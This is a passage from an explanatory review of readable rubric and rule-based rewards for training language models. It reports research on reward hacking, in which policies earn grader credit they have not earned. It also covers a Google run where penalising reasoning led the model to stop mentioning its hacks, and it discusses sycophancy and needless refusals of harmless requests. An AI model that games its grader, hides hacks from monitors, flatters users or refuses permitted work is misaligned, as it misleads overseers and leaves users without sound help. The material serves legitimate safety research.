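A language model wrote the answers used to fit the weights, four for each of about 6,700 requests. One set might have an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with forbidden content. The software looked for weights that score each better answer at least one point above each worse one. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 1.5 to an ideal refusal and 2.0 to one that lectures the user. The weight on lecturing then has to be −1.5 or lower, so that the lecturing refusal scores at most 0.5. Because there are so few weights, fitting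 them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

An overseer could easily misread such a weight. The −1.5 is the correction this particular helpfulness model needed, so it is weak evidence of how much OpenAI objects to lectures. A different helpfulness model would lead to different weights under the same policy. The sum also still contains $R_{\text{helpful}}$, which has no named parts to inspect.

The results date from 2024 and come from a model roughly the size of GPT-4. Team members rated answers without knowing which model wrote them.

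| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is low if either percentage is low. Rule-based rewards score clearly higher than the human labels, mainly because they avoid needless refusals. They beat the model trained without any safety data by only 1.3 points, and each score has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8.

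The human labels in the table are a corrected version. The first model, trained on the original labels, refused every harmless request in the test set. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparisons for harmless requests. Only a third of them included a refusal as an example of a bad answer, so refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad examples. They put refusals into all of those comparisons and trained again. A rule-based reward doesn't need this balancing, because it penalises a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one.

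The method needs a good grader. On 518 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, the largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly and the smallest 43.8%. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests. Mu and colleagues also warn that the method suits behaviour that people can divide into explicit, easily judged statements, which is harder to do for a good essay.

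### A separate checklist for every question

Rubrics extend the method to medical advice, science and other open-ended subjects. Each question has its own criteria with weights, and the grader decides whether each criterion holds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

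where $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that criterion $k$ holds and 0 otherwise. An answer earns points for having what a positive criterion describes and for avoiding what a negative one describes. The result always lies between 0 and 1.

In a hypothetical example, two answers to a user who reports chest pain are scored with a rubric. Answer X is long and informative but never mentions an ambulance. Answer Y only tells the user to call one immediately.

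| Criterion | Weight | Points for X | Points for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lists possible causes | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Lists what a doctor will ask | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Recommends a prescription drug | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reward | | 10/15 = 0.67 | 8/15 = 0.53 |

A doctor who read this rubric could see that it favours the worse answer, but reading every rubric would be much harder. Mahmoud and colleagues counted 12,956 criteria in a sample of 500 questions, about 26 per question. At that rate, their 12,519 medical training questions would have more than 300,000 criteria.

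### Credit that the answer has not earned

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on rubrics in medicine and science. One pair of runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel can be wrong too, but its members agreed with human experts about as well as human experts agree with one another.

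Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the grader credited now but had not at the previous check. They measured what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected. If an answer newly earned credit for criteria worth 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejected the one worth 3, the share would be 30%.

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
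| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the new credit was for things that no panel member could find in the answers. The figures are conservative because credit counted as earned if even one panel member approved it. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in medicine.

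The weak grader's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The policy's score peaked at step 200 with the weak grader and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but it was still improving at the end with the strong grader.

Testing the graders before training would have given a much milder warning. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel on about 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong grader agreed on about 92% of both. An overseer might accept 83%, but the test has to be repeated on what the policy produces later, as with the reward behind the spinning robot arm.

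Across all four runs, the researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three types:

- *Partly met criteria* (36.0%): the criterion has several parts and the grader accepts an answer that meets only some. An answer might tell the user to stop a drug but not to see a doctor, when the criterion requires both.
- *Unstated content* (34.6%): the grader infers a claim that the answer never makes, or overlooks a missing reason or qualification.
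- *Loose matching* (29.4%): the grader accepts a related idea, or anything on the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. An overseer can therefore look for criteria likely to cause these errors, such as those that join two requirements with "and", before choosing a grader.

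Calling three leading models for every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write ten answers to a question while it can see the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two likelihoods, the more the policy follows the rubric without being shown it. Within each run, this measure correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it, while the weak grader's score gave no signal to stop.

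### Qualities the rubric leaves out

A better grader cannot check what the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the original model. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not.

When the judges rated separate qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The judges thought the new answers covered more but were worse overall.

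The rubrics' weights may explain this. About 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% was on criteria that require the grader to check that a claim is true or that something unwanted is absent. Training raised the share of satisfied criteria from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and lowered it from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. The answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

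This is roughly what one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes, although some of the lists included correctness with a small weight. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention but hard to list every way an answer can ramble or mislead. The evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

The two comparisons also help an overseer tell whether the grader or the rubric is at fault. If a better grader applies the same rubric and disagrees with the training grader, the training grader is at fault. The rubric is probably at fault if good judges reach different verdicts once they can no longer see it.

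### Dropping criteria at random

One repair, from *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), keeps the rubric as written but ignores a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each training step. A policy might otherwise learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary because the grader then counts the answer as well organised. With dropout, the summary doesn't raise the score at steps where the organisation criterion is ignored. The grader applies the same criteria to all the policy's answers to one question in a given step, so their scores remain comparable.

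They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and measured quality on questions from other sources with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. The table shows Sonnet's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
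| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline much more than it raised the peak. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak when no criteria were dropped and 16.4 points when half were. A developer who occasionally used the stronger judge and stopped training at the peak would get most of the benefit without dropout. The medical gains of one or two points are also small for an experiment with one run per setting. Late in training, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse medical score than dropping none.

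Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric contains the same requirement twice and each copy has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit, which improved the scores further in both subjects.

Dropout cannot make up for an incomplete rubric, because over many steps the listed criteria still count roughly in proportion to their original weights.

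### Grouping criteria that must all hold

The rubric in the chest-pain example lists the ambulance, but Answer X wins because points for other items make up for the ones it loses there. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage in medicine to this property of weighted sums.

The researchers audited the reward without any training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it. An overseer could have predicted from these figures that the policy would learn to add terms and neglect the decision that matters.

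The proposed repair sorts each rubric into two to five groups. A group earns its combined weight only if all its criteria hold:

$$\text{credit for a group} = \Big(\sum_{k} |w_k|\Big)\prod_{k} q_k$$

Here $q_k$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $k$, and both the sum and the product cover the criteria in that group. Suppose the chest-pain rubric puts the ambulance and prescription-drug criteria in one group, worth 8, and the two list criteria in another, worth 7. Answer X now gets 7/15, or 0.47, and answer Y still gets 0.53, so the order reverses. The method also gives each group a *failure clause*, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

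The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward. In the table, *coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria, not used in training, that doctors wrote to judge whether an answer makes the right decision for the user.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
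| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a shorter answer limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost in training, so the weighted sum itself caused some of the harm. Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed the harm to gaps in the rubric. The two explanations are compatible, because even the full repair leaves appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model. But some of that shortfall arises because the groups' credits are still added together, so extra material can still raise the reward.

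Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the weighted sum wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, while the policy trained on the rewritten groups wrote about 5,300 and met both. In a comparison on 200 questions per subject, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

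In the last row of the table, the grader read the whole checklist and returned one score. The resulting policy did about as well as the one trained with rewritten groups, and much better than the one trained with a separate verdict and share of the reward for each criterion. This is awkward for anyone who values rubrics for their readability, because an overseer would want to inspect those separate verdicts. Groups are a compromise that provides a few verdicts per answer. But each group is in effect a long compound criterion, and the most common grader error that Mahmoud and colleagues found was accepting partly met criteria, so grouping makes a strong grader more important.

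### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps before any policy can exploit them. In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their software runs up to seven rounds of attack and repair:

1. A language model writes a bad answer that it expects to satisfy the whole rubric.
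2. The grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that its defect is real and serious.
3. Another model revises the rubric.
4. The grader checks that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria are still there.

They tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known, averaging the results over nine test sets. Rubrics that a language model wrote in one attempt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time. After the attacks and repairs, accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the gain came mostly from better criteria rather than longer lists.

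The researchers then trained three small policies on several kinds of rubric and compared the rubrics on five measures for each policy. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons, including every one that corrected for length or style. This suggests that the policies were not just padding their answers. The comparisons are only indirect evidence about reward hacking because, unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, the researchers did not track a grader's errors through training.

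This is the only one of the three repairs that can add a missing criterion. It also leaves a record of bad answers and the revisions they prompted, which an overseer could read. But an AI judge decides what counts as a defect, so any fault it misses will stay in the rubric. A policy in training also tries far more answers than an attacker can in seven rounds.

### A record behind each preference label

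Unlike an ordinary preference label, a rubric score comes with a judgment on each criterion. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, store the steps that lead to each label. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, first assigns a topic and nine yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight written rules then turn these into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The answer with the better verdict is labeled as preferred.

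Suppose a student asks, for a history class, why a famous bank robbery succeeded. The topic is illegal activity, but the student frames the question historically and does not ask for a method. Under the rules, a substantive answer is helpful compliance and a refusal is unjustified, so the answer is labeled the better response. If the language model wrongly records a request for step-by-step instructions, the answer becomes harmful compliance and the refusal becomes justified, which reverses the label. An overseer can find that one wrong attribute in the record.

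Lyu and Rahmani recomputed all 465 of their training labels from the stored attributes and rules without calling the language model again. A logic checker proved that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same case. No rule applies to 476 of the 5,120 possible combinations of attributes, and the software gives those no verdict.

The attributes were much less reliable than the rules. Six people also labelled 200 of the questions. The language model disagreed with their most common answer about whether a question asked for step-by-step instructions in 43 of 182 usable cases, each time recording a request that most people did not see. It also failed to return usable output for eight questions, all harmful requests about self-harm. Using a different language model for the questions' attributes reversed 40 or 46 of the 465 labels, depending on the model.

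The labels affected a policy's behavior. Lyu and Rahmani first assigned a question's attributes separately for each of its two answers, then assigned them once and used them for both, which reversed 65 labels. After training on the new labels, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused 40.8% of harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, about three percentage points fewer than after training on the old ones. Refusals of toxic requests did not detectably change. The experiment cannot show which labels were right, and Lyu and Rahmani did not test whether the records help people find errors. The records also cover only the labels, so the policy could still learn a spurious correlation from 465 fully documented choices.

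### A penalty on the wrong text

A sensible rule can backfire if the training software applies it to the wrong text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

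During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run where the reward no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Google wanted fewer shortcuts, but in the reasoning the penalty could act only on mentions of them. An overseer who searched the reasoning for those mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Dragan and Popa cite the run where mentions fell as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

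## A constitution turned into 329 scored behaviours

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) wrote one rubric for all questions rather than a separate one for each, which gives an overseer a single list to approve. They turned a published description of how a chatbot should behave into 329 scored items, fitted weights to the items they needed, and changed some weights to see whether trained models changed to match. They also compared rubric rewards with neural reward models when the training labels were deliberately biased.

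### From a document to a list

The document is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants from its model Claude. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but acknowledges that rules are more transparent and make violations easier to identify. A rubric shares those advantages, but it turns a text written mainly to guide judgement into a checklist.

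The researchers, who work at universities rather than Anthropic, had Claude Opus 4.7 divide up the constitution and draft the items. Each item has a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scale and notes for the grader. One item measures whether a clever argument moves the model towards crossing an absolute limit. An answer scores 0 if the model holds firm, even if it says the argument is interesting, 1 if it wavers, and 2 if it crosses the limit or comes close. An overseer who doubts the item can check it against the quotation.

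The researchers set four requirements:

- *Coverage*: the rubric includes a broad range of behaviour, because changing the weight on one behaviour could otherwise shift others that nobody is scoring.
- *Coherence*: each item measures one thing. An early item for political balance could not distinguish an answer that argued both sides from one that argued neither, so two items replaced it, one for liberal arguments and one for conservative ones.
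- *Monotonicity*: a higher score always means more of the behaviour. Feedback can be too harsh or too soft, so each fault has its own item.
- *Judgeability*: a grader can score the item from the information it has, including when the behaviour is irrelevant. A plain factual answer loses nothing for containing no criticism.

Another language model tested the drafts by scoring the same answers repeatedly, and AI editors rewrote items that it scored inconsistently or misapplied. The researchers dropped deliberate underperformance from the list because a grader who doesn't know what the model can do cannot detect it from a single answer.

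About 60% of the final items concern avoiding harm or being helpful. Many of the 329 almost never came up in the experiments, so the researchers used only 89. They kept an item if, in at least one experiment, its scores varied at least as much as those of a yes-or-no item that applies to 10% of answers (an entropy of about 0.47 bits). They also kept every item they planned to reweight. The other 240 had no weight in any reward they tested.

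### Fitting the weights to rankings

The experiments used Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, all open models. Each model scored answers on the 89 items and also ranked the answers. To rank a set, it read the whole constitution, then repeatedly picked the best remaining answer. This produced 800 rankings per model, covering political questions, harmful requests, feedback on users' work and job recommendations.

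The reward is a weighted sum of the 89 scores. The researchers fitted the weights with the Plackett–Luce formula, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings:

$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ comes next}) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{R_j}}$$

The sum covers the answers not yet ranked. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 67% chance of ranking top, and the second then has a 73% chance of beating the third. That order therefore has a 49% chance overall.

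The researchers checked the fitted reward against five existing neural reward models. On the harmful requests, the rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the neural models about as closely as the neural models agreed with one another. The reward for GPT-OSS agreed less, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was also lower on the other three kinds of question. Low agreement is not necessarily a fault, since neural reward models have their own biases. It is more worrying that the same model supplied both the scores and the rankings, so one misjudgement could affect both.

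### Scoring sycophancy by hiding the user's opinion

The first version of the sycophancy item looked for features such as praise. But praise can be deserved, and a grader who reads only the answer may not know whether the model would have praised the work anyway. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) found in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that human-written answers were classed as more sycophantic when they became more receptive to the other person's view, even though their conclusions didn't change. Penalising warmth could therefore make a chatbot colder without making it more independent.

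The final version changes the question instead:

1. A language model rewrites the user's message, removing any sign of what the user wants to hear and keeping everything else.
2. A fresh copy of the model under test answers the rewritten message.
3. The grader compares the substance of the two answers, ignoring tone and length. It records whether the original answer moved towards or away from what the user wanted, and how far, from 0 to 4.

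A shift towards the user's opinion counts as sycophancy, and a shift away from it counts under a second item, *performative independence*. Suppose a user says they like their poem, and the model would rate it 3 out of 5 without knowing the user's opinion. Five possible answers might then score as follows.

| Rating in the answer | Sycophancy | Performative independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
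| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |

A penalty on sycophancy alone would treat ratings of 1, 2 and 3 as equally good, so a model could avoid it by contradicting users. Using both penalties leaves only a rating of 3 unpenalised.

The method is noisy because a model can give two different answers to the same question by chance. The grader doesn't check whether a difference is random, and the researchers rely on averaging over many cases.

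### A weight with the wrong sign

Anthropic's constitution states that Claude "should avoid being sycophantic". Gemma was given the constitution when it ranked answers, yet when the researchers fitted weights to its rankings, the weight on sycophancy was positive. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Anyone who read Gemma's weights could see that the reward favoured sycophantic answers.

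Earlier work had found a similar tendency in human judgements. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. The effect may be smaller than that suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in three collections of human preferences. The difference was often largest where the user was right.

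To correct the reward, Gaebler and colleagues subtracted a penalty:

$$R' = R - \beta\,\sigma\,(g_{\text{sycophancy}} + g_{\text{independence}})$$

Each $g$ is an item's score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the original reward across the candidate answers, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, an answer with a sycophancy score of 2 loses two standard deviations of reward.

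The researchers then trained each model on 1,000 poems and mathematical solutions. For each text, the software chose the answer with the highest reward from five prepared answers, one for each rating, and the model learned to imitate it. After training, they gave the model each new text twice, once from a user who liked it and once from a user who disliked it, and measured the average difference between the two ratings. This test does not use the rubric's grader, so it gives independent evidence of whether the repair worked.

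As the penalty grew, the difference shrank substantially in all three models, including for written arguments, which were not in the training data. With the stronger penalties, it fell below that of the existing models tested for comparison. Some difference remained even when avoiding the two faults took priority over everything else. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to grading errors, since the software can still choose a sycophantic answer if the grader mistakenly gives it a low score.

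Another protection is a *sign constraint*. The researchers refitted the weights, requiring every desirable item to have a weight of zero or more and every undesirable item zero or less. They left the two items for political arguments unconstrained. The data then determined how much each behaviour mattered but not whether it was good or bad. Penalising sycophancy and reweighting the other items had similar effects with this version.

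Constraining the sign of a weight does less than penalising the behaviour. If the data favour a positive weight on sycophancy, the constrained fit will usually set it to zero, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages sycophancy. The constraint also hides the wrong sign, which would have warned the overseer of a problem. An overseer could first fit the weights without constraints, look for wrong signs, and decide what to do about them.

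The correct sign on one item doesn't guarantee that the others are harmless either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using an AI judge whose criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions. Still, a rubric that penalises sycophancy by name could partly reward it under "supportiveness", and overseers could only find the net effect by testing the trained model.

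### Changing political lean and helpfulness

Most people would call sycophancy a fault, but they disagree about politics and how much caution is right. Gaebler and colleagues tested whether a developer could choose a behaviour in these two areas by changing the weights.

The political experiment used 2,000 questions on 25 topics, such as immigration and gun control. Each question had nine prepared answers that argued the liberal and conservative sides to different degrees. The new reward was

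$$R' = R + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\sigma\,(g_{\text{conservative}} - g_{\text{liberal}})$$

so with $\beta = 1$, an answer gains one standard deviation if it scores one level higher on conservative arguments and one level lower on liberal ones. A negative $\beta$ does the opposite. A separate model, GPT-5.6-luna, judged on a scale from −3 to +3 whether liberal or conservative Americans would prefer the trained model's answers.

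Raising $\beta$ moved all three models towards conservative answers, including on seven topics left out of training, among them abortion, guns and climate. Varying $\beta$ produced a range of answers comparable to the spread among existing open and closed models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that spread.

For helpfulness, the researchers used requests where the more helpful of two recorded answers was also the less safe one. They added reward for four items, including "treating the user as an intelligent adult" and "brilliant-friend engagement", and did not change the weights on any of the harm items. The trained models became more helpful and also more harmful. In a weighted sum, a large enough bonus outweighs the penalties for harm, so adding reward for these items can lead a model to help with dangerous requests, which an overseer would not expect from the items' names.

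This trade-off partly reflects the choice of requests, since the researchers kept only those where helpfulness and safety conflict. For these requests, a developer can choose a balance by changing one number, without collecting new preferences.

When both settings were varied together, changing the political lean had little effect on harmfulness. Raising helpfulness mostly left the models in the same political order, but it made some of the most conservative ones, especially Gemma, more liberal.

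Scores on 200 general-knowledge questions varied little across the settings. On a test of following instructions, Gemma generally scored above its untrained version, while Qwen and GPT-OSS scored below theirs. The scores did not fall steadily as the sycophancy penalty increased, so the extra training probably caused these differences, not the size of the penalty.

### Labels that favour stereotypes

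The bias experiment gave the model a description of a person and two job openings, and the model recommended one of the jobs. Women held at least 90% of the jobs in one occupation and at most 10% in the other. Each description appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's. A model that ignored the name would make a stereotypical recommendation 50% of the time.

Originally, 52% to 58% of the preference labels favoured the stereotypical job, depending on which model made them. The researchers then reversed each of the other labels with probability $q$. If 55% of the labels originally favoured that job, $q = 0.4$ raises the share to about 73%, and $q = 1$ raises it to 100%.

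They trained five neural reward models on these labels and fitted rubric rewards to the same labels, then used each reward to choose answers for training a policy. As $q$ rose, policies trained with neural rewards recommended stereotypical jobs substantially more often. They also made more stereotypical film recommendations, although the biased labels concerned only jobs. Policies trained with rubric rewards changed little on either task, with or without sign constraints.

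The rubric resists this bias because no item scores which group benefits. One item scores whether a recommendation changes when the grader's software removes the person's identity, and a change in either direction gets the same score. Suppose the jobs are dental hygienist and electrician, and the model recommends electrician when it doesn't know the person's name. If it recommends dental hygienist when it does know the name, it scores 3 on this item.

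| Person | Job the biased label prefers | Its score | Rejected job | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley | Dental hygienist | 3 | Electrician | 0 |
| Michael | Electrician | 0 | Dental hygienist | 3 |

Ashley's label is evidence for a positive weight on the item, and Michael's is equally strong evidence for a negative one. Together they favour a weight of zero, so the reward cannot learn the stereotype from this item. A neural reward model takes the names as input, so it can learn that Ashley should get one job and Michael the other.

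The protection is incomplete even in this example. Fair labels would have preferred electrician for both people and trained the reward to penalise unequal treatment. Biased labels remove that penalty, though they can't replace it with a reward for stereotypes. A rubric could also learn the stereotype indirectly if another item correlated with stereotypical answers.

The comparison was not quite even, because the neural models trained on 400 job preferences, all subject to the same reversals, while the rubric reward used 200 of those preferences plus the 600 unaltered rankings from the other experiments. The unaltered rankings may have helped keep its weights stable.

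### The same biased scores for both methods

An earlier study of university admissions avoids that problem because every method learned from the same biased scores. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used 1,112 master's programme applications that admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these as the true scores and created the biased ones by adding an average of $b$ points to men's scores and subtracting an average of $b$ points from women's.

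One model predicted the biased scores from *embeddings*, lists of unnamed numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Another used 396 named features that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendation letters. A language model extracted these features, which did not include gender.

To measure bias, the researchers changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender in each application and compared the predictions. They proved that

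$$\text{bias} = \text{bias without the added points} + 2b\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is how much the change raises the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. For the embeddings, $\Delta$ was 0.91 and the bias without the added points was −0.64. With $b = 2.5$, the same application would therefore score about 3.9 points higher as a man's than as a woman's. If a representation contains no information about gender, $\Delta$ is zero and the added points have no effect on this measure.

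Given one man's application and one woman's, a model using the embeddings could tell which was which 99.6% of the time. Removing names and pronouns first reduced this only to 81.3%. A model using the named features was right 61.7% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

When admitting the top 20% of applicants, the embedding model selected almost no women at $b = 2.5$. The model with named features showed almost no bias at any level, and the applicants it admitted had higher true scores. A model with both kinds of input predicted the biased scores more accurately than the model with named features alone, but the true scores less accurately, so an overseer who chose between the two by accuracy on the available labels would pick the wrong one.

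Using named features does not prevent every bias. Isley and colleagues also simulated evaluators who favoured economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men. Changing the indications of an applicant's gender still did not change the predictions, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the favouritism grew, because degree subject was one of the named features and its weight reflected the bias.

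A short list is therefore useful here because the fitting method cannot learn about anything left off it. The route planner failed for the same reason, since it could not learn about schools from any number of drivers. The method cannot tell a prejudice from a legitimate concern that the designers forgot, so someone has to decide which omissions are deliberate. Isley and colleagues point to medical settings where membership of a group helps to predict risk, and where leaving it out could make decisions worse.

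### What the fixed pool of answers leaves untested

In all the language-model experiments, the policies learned by imitating the best of two to nine prepared answers. The software scored each answer once and reused the scores for every setting. A policy therefore could not try thousands of new answers and find ones the grader overrated, as rubric-trained policies have done under continued reinforcement learning. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether their reward would remain reliable under such training.

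They also ran each setting only once, so their margins of error cover variation between questions but not between training runs. Variation between runs can matter, as it did for the reward models that differed only in their random seeds.

The researchers deliberately reweighted just eight of the 89 items: two for political arguments, four for helpfulness and two for sycophancy. They made all the corrections themselves and had built an experiment around sycophancy, so its weight was an obvious one to check. Another overseer would have had to find it among the 89. Each item's scale specifies whether a high score is good or bad, so a simple program could help by listing every weight with the wrong sign. The program would not have flagged "brilliant-friend engagement", whose positive weight looks reasonable.

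## People asked to read, tune and edit rewards

A readable reward is useful only if people can find and fix its faults, usually without a hint about where to look. Several experiments have tested whether people can do this, but none asked participants to audit a neural reward model. They therefore measure how well people handle readable rewards, but not how much worse people would do with unreadable ones.

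### Experts who tune rewards by trial and error

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, and examined ten of them in detail. Eight author teams explained how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum of features, trained a car on it, watched the car drive, and adjusted the weights or features until they were satisfied.

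Knox and colleagues checked the finished rewards by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate gave the car that crashed a higher total.

They also calculated how rare crashes must be before a reward favours driving over staying parked. Suppose a reward gives 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that completes five trips for every crash earns 5 × 10 − 50 = 0, the same as a parked car, so the reward favours driving if crashes are any rarer. If each full trip is 10 km long and the car crashes halfway through a sixth, this means one crash every 55 km. The most cautious of the nine rewards would still favour driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US are roughly estimated to.

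An overseer could find this fault with only the weights and some arithmetic. Reading the weights one at a time would not reveal it, because a crash penalty of 50 looks severe until someone compares it with the total reward the car gets for driving. Outsiders could rarely do this arithmetic, since only one of the ten papers fully described its reward and the related training settings.

Knox and colleagues list eight such checks. Others detect missing features, such as passenger comfort, and features that count the same harm twice, such as separate penalties for collisions and repair costs. At least 13 of the 19 papers used rewards for a style of driving instead of its outcome. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

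Trial and error is common outside driving too. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The researchers also gave 30 experts a small task called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves on a four-by-four grid and should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It can drink only at the water, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

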